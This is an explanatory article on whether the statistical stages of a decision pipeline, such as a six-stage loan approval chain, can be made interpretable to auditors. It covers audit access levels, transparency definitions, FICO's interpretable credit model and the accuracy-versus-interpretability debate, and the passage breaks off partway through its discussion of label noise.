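# Can every statistical component of a decision system be made interpretable to auditors?

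## What are the statistical components of a decision system, and what does an auditor do with them?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies often decide about people through a decision pipeline, a sequence of models, rules and human steps in which each stage's output feeds the next and the last stage yields a decision. Some stages are statistical components, which developers fit to data from past cases. Others are rules that someone wrote down. An auditor is a person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that examines the system against a standard and did not build it. An auditor can read a written rule, but a statistical component may contain only thousands or billions of fitted numbers. Researchers and regulators disagree about how far anyone can, or must, understand what those numbers do.

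### A loan application in six stages

Suppose a woman applies to a US bank for a $10,000 personal loan. She uploads her payslips, and a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) extracts a monthly income of $3,200. A fraud-check vendor returns a score of 12 out of 100, which is low. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders, returns a credit score of 640. The bank's own default model uses these three numbers, the size of the loan and her existing debts to estimate a 9% probability that she will fail to repay. The bank refuses every application at 8% or above. A loan officer reviews each refusal before the letter goes out, and confirms hers.

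| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who owns it | Statistical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader | Images of payslips | Monthly income | An AI company that sells access to its language model | Yes |
| Fraud score | Device, address and application details | A number from 0 to 100 | A vendor | Yes |
| Credit score | Repayment records | A three-digit number | A credit bureau | Yes |
| Default model | Income, both scores, loan size, debts | A probability of default | The bank | Yes |
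| Cut-off rule | The probability of default | Approve or refuse | The bank | No, a written rule |
| Human reviewer | The refused application and its scores | Refusal confirmed or reversed | The bank | No, a person |

The default model is also a junction, the place where the outputs of several components come together.

Real lenders run chains much like this one. Upstart (2020), a US lending platform, told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, that its underwriting model consisted of a default model and a prepayment model, which estimates the risk that a borrower repays early. Together they used more than 800 variables. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by Relman Colfax, the law firm that later examined the system, describes how Upstart combined the two predictions into an estimate of the loan's cash flow.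 A bank's "model" may therefore contain several components and a junction of its own. An accounting adviser quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) said that banks use AI mainly for legwork on loan files, such as refreshing a credit score or matching terms within loan documents. The bank ING is using AI to speed up mortgage applications, according to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* (2026).

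### Statistical components and written rules

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US banking agencies in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet. It also excludes deterministic rule-based processes, which follow fixed instructions and always give the same output for the same input, if no such theory underlies their design or use.

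By that test, the fraud score, the credit score and the default model are all models. Dividing the applicant's monthly debt payments by her income is arithmetic, and the 8% cut-off is a rule. The payslip reader falls outside the guidance because a footnote excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves its governance to each bank's own risk management. It is still a statistical component, because its way of finding the income on a payslip comes from training data rather than written instructions. Conversely, a pricing formula that an economist derived from theory, without fitting it to data, could count as a model for the agencies but would not be a statistical component.

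Whether a cut-off is a rule or an estimate depends on how it was chosen. If the bank's credit committee chose 8% because that was the most risk it would accept, the cut-off is a rule. If an analyst searched ten years of past loans for the cut-off that would have earned the most, then 8% is itself an estimate, and an auditor has reason to ask which loans the analyst used. A refusal can also depend on both a rule and an estimate. On Upstart's platform, each partner lender wrote its own credit policy, and the model evaluated only the loans that met it. But the model could still turn away an applicant who met the policy if the interest rate it assigned her, a statistical output, exceeded the maximum the lender's programme allowed, a written rule.

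Some of a model's inputs may themselves be outputs of other models. In this pipeline, the default model's columns for income and credit score are both produced this way, though to an auditor they look like plain facts about the applicant. The closest published match is an experiment in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021). The researchers divided the 22 inputs of a home-equity credit data set into fraud, credit and bank data. They trained one model to produce a fraud score and another to produce a credit score, then fed both scores into a third model that stood for the bank's. Each model notionally belonged to a separate institution. The raw data was layered too, as it originally contained a column named "ExternalRiskEstimate", which the researchers removed for clarity. Someone who studies only the bank's model in such a chain learns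 that the fraud and credit scores matter, but not what goes into them, so Chen and colleagues developed a way to pass explanations back along the chain to the original data.

### Who audits, and what they may see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation. Internal auditors come from within it, while external auditors are independent but work under contract to it. Third-party auditors, who include regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, have no such contract. Courts also belong on the list, because a judge can order that a system be opened to experts.

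These people examine the same pipeline for different things. Internal auditors at a bank mostly check whether the system works as documented. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, they evaluate whether the bank manages its models rigorously and effectively and whether staff follow the related policies, but they do not build or validate the models again. In the loan pipeline, an internal auditor might check that somebody tested the default model before its first use and that the cut-off in the software is the one the credit committee approved.

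Outside auditors more often ask whether a system is fair and lawful. Relman Colfax examined Upstart's model under a December 2020 agreement between the company and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The firm asked whether any input acted as a close proxy for a protected trait such as race, whether approvals or prices were worse for a protected group, and whether a less discriminatory model could predict about as well. New York City requires a narrower audit of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, an independent auditor must calculate, among other figures, the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and the ratios between those rates. If a tool selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.6. The auditor can calculate this without understanding how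 the tool works. The city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process it is part of.

Regulators ask similar questions with legal authority. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card and car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners asked whether outcomes differed by race and ethnicity, whether lenders had reviewed the inputs before using them, and whether they had checked that the reasons given to rejected applicants were accurate. Courts tend to ask an even narrower question, whether a particular output can count as evidence against a particular person.

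How well an auditor can answer depends on access, of which there are roughly three sorts.

An auditor with access only to a system's outputs submits inputs and records what comes back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and notes that it keeps an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. An auditor who could only send complete applications to the bank and read its decisions would not know whether a given refusal came from the fraud score or from a misread payslip.

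Access to documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers methods, training data, test results and details of deployment. The CFPB had this kind of access to Upstart, which had to supply the results of its own tests and a technical report describing aspects of each component of its model. For a pipeline, the most useful document may be what Cen and Alur call the skeleton, which describes the components and how they connect but omits their fitted numbers.

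Those fitted numbers are the weights. An auditor who has both the weights and the code can inspect the computation itself, which is called white-box access. Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and having the weights to also being able to inspect every component. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe many levels of access, in which the auditor first sees only the prediction, then the raw score behind it, and then the inner layers of a neural network one by one, starting nearest the output. The paper treats the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available for analysis as separate resources.

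An auditor's access usually depends on who the auditor is. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have partial access, regulators have something between partial and full access, and independent researchers, civil society and users see only outputs. Professional standards also support giving internal auditors the most access. They expect unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and staff they need, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 74*), the authorities that police high-risk systems (for a bank, normally its financial supervisor) get full access to documentation and development data, so far as their tasks require it. They get source code only on a reasoned request,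 when they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and when checks based on data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Courts have ordered the disclosure of source code in some criminal cases. In early 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) explains that the order lets defence experts examine the code but does not make it public. The ruling, published by the New Jersey Courts, cites a 2008 precedent in which the state's highest court made a breathalyzer manufacturer disclose its code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors.

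In a pipeline, though, access varies by stage as well as by auditor. The imagined bank's internal auditors can inspect the inside of the default model, but not of the payslip reader, the fraud score or the credit score, because those belong to other companies. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold the underlying code, data or methodology. An auditor can thus have white-box access to one of the four statistical components and be able to do little more with the other three than query them, as a member of the public might, but many more times.

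### The vocabulary of explanation

A model is interpretable if a trained person can follow its computation. Suppose a lender's scorecard starts everyone at 50 points, adds 20 for a monthly income above $3,000, subtracts 30 for a missed payment in the past year, and approves at 60. An applicant with a monthly income of $3,200 and one missed payment in the past year scores 40, and she can check the sum herself. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule lists among the broadly interpretable techniques. It also cautions about size, since a tree with thousands of branches is hard for anyone to follow.

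A black box is a model whose computation is too complicated to follow, or is secret. A random forest, which pools the verdicts of hundreds of decision trees, is a black box of the complicated sort: a person can read any one tree but cannot hold the combined vote of 500 in mind. The credit bureau's score might be a black box of the secret sort. It could be as simple as the scorecard above, and the bank would not know. (Black-box access is a different matter, because it describes the auditor's position and not the model.)

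For a black box, people use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. An analyst might raise the applicant's credit score ten points at a time, hold everything else fixed, and plot how the default probability changes. The plot describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show how the model calculates the probability.

An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for one output, always relative to a comparison case. Suppose the bank compares the applicant, at 9%, with a typical borrower at 5%, who differs from her only in income and credit score. The attribution divides the four-point difference between those two inputs. Putting her credit score into the typical borrower's file raises the probability from 5% to 7%, putting in only her income raises it to 6%, and putting in both raises it to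 9%. The credit score therefore gets two points if it is added first and three if it is added second, and income gets the rest. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over the possible orders, giving the credit score 2.5 points and income 1.5. With the 22 inputs in Chen and colleagues' data, there are about 10^21 orders, so software has to estimate the average or find a shortcut.

The explanation of a prediction depends on the group used for comparison. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death by comparing him first with the general population and then with other older men. His age and sex accounted for much of the explanation in the first comparison. When he was compared with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared and physical activity mattered much more. A lender explaining a refusal must likewise choose whether to compare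 the applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The applicant might be told that with a monthly income of $3,700 instead of $3,200, her default probability would have been 7.8% and the bank would have approved the loan. This doesn't show how much each input contributed, but it gives her something she could act on.

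Faithfulness, which the ICO calls fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose an analyst fits a small decision tree to imitate the default model, and the tree matches the model's decision on 940 of 1,000 applications. For the other 60, the tree gives clear reasons for a decision the model did not make. Even where the decisions match, the tree may have reached them in a different way from the model.

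Explanations also differ in whether they cover one decision or a whole model. The ICO calls these local and global explanations. The applicant's attribution and counterfactual are both local because they concern only her file, and another person's could be quite different. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for instance that the default probability falls steadily as income rises and levels off above $6,000. A refusal letter requires a local explanation, while an examiner checking whether any input stands in for race needs a global one. An interpretable model such as the scorecard can provide both, because its few rules apply to everybody and anyone can work through them for a single case.

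Accuracy is also a property of a whole model, and in credit scoring it is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where a positive case in lending is typically a borrower who defaulted. Suppose a model gave default probabilities of 12% and 7% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 9%, 5% and 3% to three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the model ranks the defaulter higher in all but one (7% against 9%), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Chen and colleagues' simulated bank model reached 0.681 on the home-equity data, and the model of mortality risk reached 0.872. The AUC depends only on how the model orders cases. If the bank halved every probability its default model produced, the AUC would not change,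 but the 8% cut-off would let through many more loans.

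## What would it take for every component to be interpretable?

A trained person can "follow" a model's computation in at least three senses, and a model may satisfy one without the others. Lipton (2016) distinguished these senses in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* because researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Anyone who demands that every stage of a pipeline be interpretable has to choose among these senses.

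### Lipton's three senses of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can use the fitted numbers to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, fitted number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method rather than the finished model. A method has it if mathematicians understand how it behaves, for instance if they can prove that it will settle on a single solution even with new data.

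Suppose the bank had built its default model as a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With five inputs, a loan officer could reproduce the applicant's 9% on a calculator, so the model would be simulatable. Its training would also have a single best solution. But the model would be only partly decomposable. The weight on income shows that higher income lowers the predicted risk, but the weight on the fraud score is harder to interpret because only the vendor can explain that score.

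A credit score might pass all three tests at the company that designed it but fail them all at the bank. According to Lipton, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which designs credit scores, trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that a borrower's record of payments makes up 35% of a FICO score and the amount she owes another 30%. How long she has had credit counts for 15%, while recent borrowing and the variety of her credit count for 10% each. The bank's auditors can read these percentages but cannot recompute the applicant's 640 from them.

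The neural network that reads payslips would fail every test. Nobody can step through its billions of multiplications or say what one weight stands for, and training a deep neural network isn't guaranteed to work on a new problem. The loan officer who reviews refusals would also fail, because, as Lipton points out, people have none of these forms of transparency, although they can give reasons for their decisions.

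A linear model might have 3,000 inputs that software generated by combining the columns of a credit file, such as the logarithm of last quarter's card balance divided by the three-year average. Its training is still well understood, so it keeps its algorithmic transparency. But nobody can multiply 3,000 inputs by their weights in a sitting, and few people could say what a weight of 0.04 on that example input means. Lipton concluded that linear models lose simulatability when they have very many inputs and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered. A decision tree with three questions is easy to simulate, but if the data provider has renamed the columns V1 to V20 to protect customers' privacy, no one can say what the questions are about. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) therefore seems wrong to treat the senses as nested levels, with every simulatable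 model also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies lending, suggests that a regression with hundreds of inputs chosen by machine learning may be roughly as transparent as a conventional one. This is fair if each input has a plain meaning and the auditor wants to check them one at a time. It is harder to accept if the auditor wants to understand the whole model at once, and some lenders' models have over a thousand inputs. Individual weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Similarly, the weight on an applicant's number of open accounts could change sign once the bank adds the length of her credit history.

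There is no standard way to measure any of this. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes. An auditor could similarly give staff a scorecard and twenty files and count how many scores they get right. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets but did not try to score interpretability itself, because no accepted objective measure exists. It relied on limits such as a maximum of six levels for a decision tree. It also used "algorithmic transparency" for models whose path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Lipton meant something different by the term, so an auditor who reads it in a vendor's brochure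 should ask which meaning applies.

### What the demand implies for a whole pipeline

Lipton was writing about single models, where decomposability requires every input to have a meaning. In a pipeline, the inputs of a late stage are often the outputs of earlier ones, so every stage's inputs must have a meaning, back to the raw data. A pipeline also has a junction and a cut-off, each of which needs its own explanation.

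| Requirement | What an auditor of the loan pipeline would need | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful raw inputs | A plain definition of every field in the repayment records and device data | The model |
| Meaningful intermediate scores | What a fraud score of 12 or a credit score of 640 stands for | The model |
| A readable computation at each stage | The steps from payslip to income, from repayment records to credit score, and so on | The model |
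| An explained junction | How the default model sets the two scores against income, debts and loan size | The model |
| A justified target variable | Why the bank counts a certain kind of late payment as a default | A choice around the model |
| A justified cut-off | Why the bank refuses at 8% and not at 6% or 10% | A choice around the model |
| A record of versions | Which version of each component was running on the day of the decision | A choice around the model |

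Besides a label, an auditor needs to know what an intermediate score's values mean in terms of actual outcomes. If the fraud vendor can show that three in every thousand applications with a score of 12 turned out to be fraudulent, an auditor can judge whether the bank uses the score sensibly, which isn't possible if the vendor will say only that 12 is safer than 13.

The target variable is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. In the FICO data that Chen, Lin and colleagues used, a borrower counts as bad if she was at least 90 days late at any point in the 24 months after opening the account. Someone who fell 95 days behind during a hospital stay and then repaid everything has the same label as someone who never paid again. Even if auditors can read every weight in a model, it can still predict something the bank should not base refusals on. The choice of past cases also matters,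 and FICO did not disclose the rule it used to select these borrowers as likely to be at risk.

Justifying a cut-off takes facts from outside the default model. Suppose a repaid $10,000 loan earns the bank $800 and a default costs it $9,200. Lending then breaks even at a default probability of 8%, because 92% of $800 and 8% of $9,200 are both $736. An auditor can check this calculation and whether 8% of the borrowers the model scores at 8% default. If 12% do, the cut-off is in the wrong place despite the correct arithmetic.

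An auditor who examines a refusal six months later needs the versions of the components that produced it, rather than the current ones. Suppose the vendor retrains its fraud score in March while the bank's default model still relies on weights it learned from the old scores. A score of 12 in April may then mean something different from a score of 12 in February. If each of the four statistical components changes once a quarter, the system changes sixteen times a year, and any of those changes could alter the decision on an identical file.

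### Annotating the parts and their combination

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test that an auditor could apply for the requirements that concern the model. The test represents the model as a graph, with points for operations and arrows for the flow of data, and requires the model's maker to annotate it. Each annotation identifies a piece of the graph, states a hypothesis about what that piece does, and gives evidence for it.

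The evidence can be a derivation. Suppose one piece computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive, and the hypothesis is that it creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The derivative, 2β₁(age − 50), is negative below 50, zero at 50 and positive above it, which proves the hypothesis. When a piece is too complicated for a derivation, the maker can run an experiment, such as removing the piece and recording how the predictions change. By this standard, an attribution such as a list of Shapley values is not an explanation, because it contains no hypothesis about how the model works, though it may serve as evidence for one.

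A leaf annotation explains one piece in isolation, and a composition annotation explains how pieces combine. Merry and colleagues illustrate the need for both with a model in which one piece computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Even with a complete account of each piece, an auditor would not know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or includes an interaction. Suppose a patient's baseline risk is 2%, her age alone would raise it to 6%, and her blood pressure alone would raise it to 4%. Her risk is 8% if the model adds the two increases but 12% if it multiplies the baseline by three and then by two, and the leaf annotations could be the same in both cases.

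Merry and colleagues annotated PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The annotations include one leaf for each of the model's 12 predictors, four compositions for clinical groups such as demographics and biomarkers, and one composition for the whole model. The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the ordinary hazard scale. It also has an interaction term for age and blood pressure.

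The test also covers linear models with thousands of inputs, such as the regression with 10,000 that Merry and colleagues consider. Each input can have a leaf annotation stating its weight. A composition annotation saying that all 10,000 add up would be true, but most people would learn nothing from it except that the model is linear. If the inputs fall into natural groups, the maker can explain each group and then how the groups combine. If software generated the inputs and no such groups exist, the maker can't explain the combination, however clear each weight is. A dense neural network fails earlier, because nothing in its structure shows which subsets of its connections do something meaningful. Even a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections and therefore about 10^101 possible subsets.

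Merry and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in another way, although their formal definition uses "iff" (if and only if). Much also depends on judgement. The evidence must be of a kind that the intended audience accepts, but the maker of the model chooses the audience. The PREDICT annotations are for academics with experience of predictive models, and a patient or a bank examiner might need different ones. Leaf annotations are meant for "primitive" pieces, but the definition sets no limit on their size. A bank could treat the whole fraud score as one piece, support a vague hypothesis about it with a few hundred queries, and say that it had covered that stage. The framework also does not assess whether an explanation is useful or whether the model is right about the world.

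Still, the proposal gives an auditor a specific claim to dispute. A bank's claim that its default model is interpretable is hard to check, but an auditor could test in an afternoon whether the model adds the effects of income and credit score on a logarithmic scale.

### A credit model built to be read

In 2018 FICO set a public challenge to build a credit-risk model that was both accurate and explainable. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), a cleaned copy of the challenge data, holds 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs each. Chen, Lundberg and Lee later divided these data among an imaginary fraud scorer, credit scorer and bank. FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. To choose the top team, it considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took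 to go through them.

Most entrants built a black box and then explained it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) instead built an interpretable model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, and received FICO's Recognition Award. Cynthia Rudin, a member of the team, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. The team's task was easier because each of the 23 inputs already had a plain meaning.

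Their two-layer additive risk model sorts the inputs into ten subscales of one to four related inputs each. It first cuts every input into ranges and gives each range a number of points. On the external risk estimate, for example, a value below 64 gets 1.799 points, 64 to 70 gets 1.017, and 81 or more gets −1.094. Within each subscale, the model adds the points to a constant and converts the total into a probability of default with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second layer multiplies each subscale's probability r_k by a weight α_k, adds a constant b, and applies the same function again:

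r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The training also keeps certain effects running in one direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, can never count against an applicant.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) contains the fullest published trace of an applicant through the model. Bertossi, Li and colleagues rebuilt the model to compare methods of explanation. Their version differs slightly from the original and classes an applicant as high risk when its output is above 0.5.

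| Subscale | Some of the applicant's data | Subscale risk | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 61 | 0.826 | 1.566 | 1.293 |
| Age of accounts | Oldest 198 months, newest 14 | 0.469 | 2.527 | 1.184 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 25 | 0.451 | 2.156 | 0.973 |
| Number of accounts | 27, none opened in the past year | 0.443 | 0.359 | 0.159 |
| Delinquency | 89% of accounts never late | 0.685 | 2.545 | 1.743 |
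| Instalment loans | 75% of the original amount still owed | 0.527 | 0.913 | 0.482 |
| Credit inquiries | Latest 11 months ago | 0.317 | 3.004 | 0.953 |
| Revolving balance | 67% of credit limit in use | 0.650 | 1.924 | 1.251 |
| High utilisation | 2 accounts | 0.649 | 0.987 | 0.641 |
| Accounts with a balance | 75% | 0.611 | 0.296 | 0.181 |

The weighted scores add up to 8.86, and the final risk is 0.615, so the model classes the applicant as high risk. The published trace omits the constant b, but a reader can recover it from the other numbers, which nobody could do with a forest of 500 trees. A risk of 0.615 corresponds to a total of about 0.47 before the last conversion, so b must be about 0.47 − 8.86, or −8.39.

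Someone who can follow the calculation may still not know which reason to give the applicant. The original team's method takes the two subscales with the highest weighted scores and lists up to two factors from each. For this applicant, it lists delinquency first. But Bertossi and colleagues found that changing either of the listed delinquency factors would not alter the outcome, whereas raising the external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would. With their weights, that change lowers the subscale's risk from 0.83 to 0.19 and the final risk to about 0.37. The ranking also favours subscales with large weights, even where the applicant looks safe. Credit inquiries have the lowest risk of the ten subscales, yet they contribute more to the total than high utilisation does. In the original team's demonstration, two of the four reasons given for a 95.2% risk were that the average age of the accounts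 was 48 months or less and that it was 69 months or less, although the first makes the second redundant.

The model lost no measurable accuracy on these data by being interpretable. In ten rounds of testing on held-out applications, Chen, Lin and colleagues recorded an average accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. (Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 52% of the time.) According to slides by Rudin on the Philadelphia Fed's website, the best black boxes reached 73% accuracy, for boosted decision trees, and an AUC of 0.80, for a two-layer neural network. The differences are too small to show that the interpretable model was better, since its accuracy typically varied by two percentage points between rounds. The black boxes also did this well only on inputs that the team had divided into ranges. On the original columns, the best reached 70.9% and 0.782. A plain logistic regression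 on the divided inputs reached 73.1% and 0.801, so much of the gain came from preparing the data and little from the form of the model. These results come from a single data set, so they cannot show how often an interpretable model matches the best black boxes.

If accuracy is no obstacle, a lender needs another reason to keep its model secret. The 2018 entry acknowledges that a readable model may be bad for business, and questions whether FICO would want to release one even if it existed. Another reason is that applicants might game a published model. Lipton gives the example of a borrower who asks for higher credit limits, which improves her debt ratio without making her any better able to repay. Chen, Lin and colleagues reply that in a properly built score, whatever raises the score should also lower the risk. That is a good aim, but Lipton's example shows that real scores can fall short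 of it. Gaming is a concern if the model is published, but not if an auditor reads it in confidence.

Of the requirements for a pipeline, the two-layer model best meets those for readable computation and for the junction, where a weighted sum combines ten probabilities. It does worse on the choices around the model, because the team had no part in choosing the target variable, which FICO supplied. The record of versions was also poor. Bertossi and colleagues wanted to use the exact model, but they found that the 2018 paper gave too little information to replicate it and that the online demonstration did not seem to match the paper's description. Although the model was designed for complete openness, an auditor in 2020 would have had no reliable way to tell which version the demonstration showed. The longer 2021 paper set out the equations and the training in more detail.

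The inputs still have to be made interpretable. The external risk estimate, the input that could reverse the decision in the trace, is the output of another model. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe it as a "consolidated version of risk markers" from an outside source. It has its own subscale in the two-layer model, where an auditor can see how a value of 61 affects the applicant's risk. To find out why she has a 61, the auditor would need the records and methods of whoever produced the estimate.

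## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tables of data?

On FICO's home-equity data, a readable model predicted defaults as well as the best black boxes. Researchers disagree about how often lenders, hospitals and courts can expect the same result. The dispute is mostly about tabular data, where each row is a case and each column has its own meaning, such as income or the number of late payments. In the loan pipeline, the fraud score, the credit score and the default model all use tables, while the payslip reader uses images.

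### The two positions

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, thought that gaining accuracy usually meant giving up interpretability. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote in 2001, and he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Rudin (2025) quotes and disputes these remarks in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A simple argument for Breiman's view is that a scorecard can express only some of the patterns that a forest of 500 trees can, so if the true risk depends on a complicated combination of inputs, the scorecard will miss part of it.

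Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when structured data has meaningful columns and has been prepared properly, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks, random forests and boosted decision trees (long sequences of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). She allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but says she has not come across one. She also objects to a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

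One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, as Rudin notes, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best black box trained on the same data. To support that broader claim, she relies on other studies of reoffending, in which standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate.

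Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. In her 2025 paper, Rudin suggests that Breiman had in mind only linear models and the trees grown by CART, a 1984 program that picks one split at a time without searching for the best tree overall. A linear model changes the score by the same amount for every year of age. An additive model, which sums one curve per input, can predict a risk of reoffending that falls through a person's twenties and thirties and then levels off, and one plot still shows the whole effect of age. If additive models count as simple, the case for a trade-off has to rest on the interactions between inputs that they miss.

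### Why a good simple model may exist

Breiman also supplied the idea that Rudin now uses against him. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work with a formal definition. For a class of models F and a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

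R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data and f* is the model in F with the lowest error. Suppose F contains every decision tree with up to six levels, the best of them is wrong about 27% of borrowers, and θ is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every such tree that is wrong about 28% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in F that belong to the set.

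Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tried seven methods on FICO's data. Six came within 0.02 of one another in AUC but relied on different inputs. When the researchers shuffled the external risk estimate among applicants, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the logistic regression's by 2%. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but left the two-layer model's unchanged. The researchers also found, in 8.1 seconds, a single tree with seven leaves that was right about 72% of the time.

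An auditor should be wary because two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same applicant. If each is right about 73% of applicants, they could in principle disagree about as many as 54% of them, provided they never made a mistake about the same person. Real models disagree far less than that, but a bank that replaces its black box with an equally accurate scorecard will still refuse some people it used to approve and approve some it used to refuse.

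If there are many good models, some of them may be simple. Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good. The probability that a random sample of 526 contains no good models is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models to be as likely to include a good one. As Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, nobody chooses interpretable models at random. The case only illustrates how the odds of finding a good simple model depend on the Rashomon ratio, which is the fraction of models that are good.

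The more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, where two models are close if they give similar outputs. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, so a small change in a model's outputs can cause only a small change in its error. If several balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each has a good complex model at its centre and so must also contain a simple one. A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four simple models that are about as accurate as the best complex one.

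### Why noise matters

The argument depends on a large Rashomon set, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect one when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. A borrower with a good income and a clean record may lose her job and default, while a riskier one inherits some money and repays. The bank could not have predicted either event from the borrowers' files. The paper cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy.

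Their explanation has four steps, and the first is that noise makes error rates harder to measure. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong in 26% of cases, made up of the 18% it had right before the outcome was reversed and the 8% it had wrong where the outcome stayed the same. In a test on 1,000 cases, the measured error rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.9 percentage points without the noise and 1.4 points with it.

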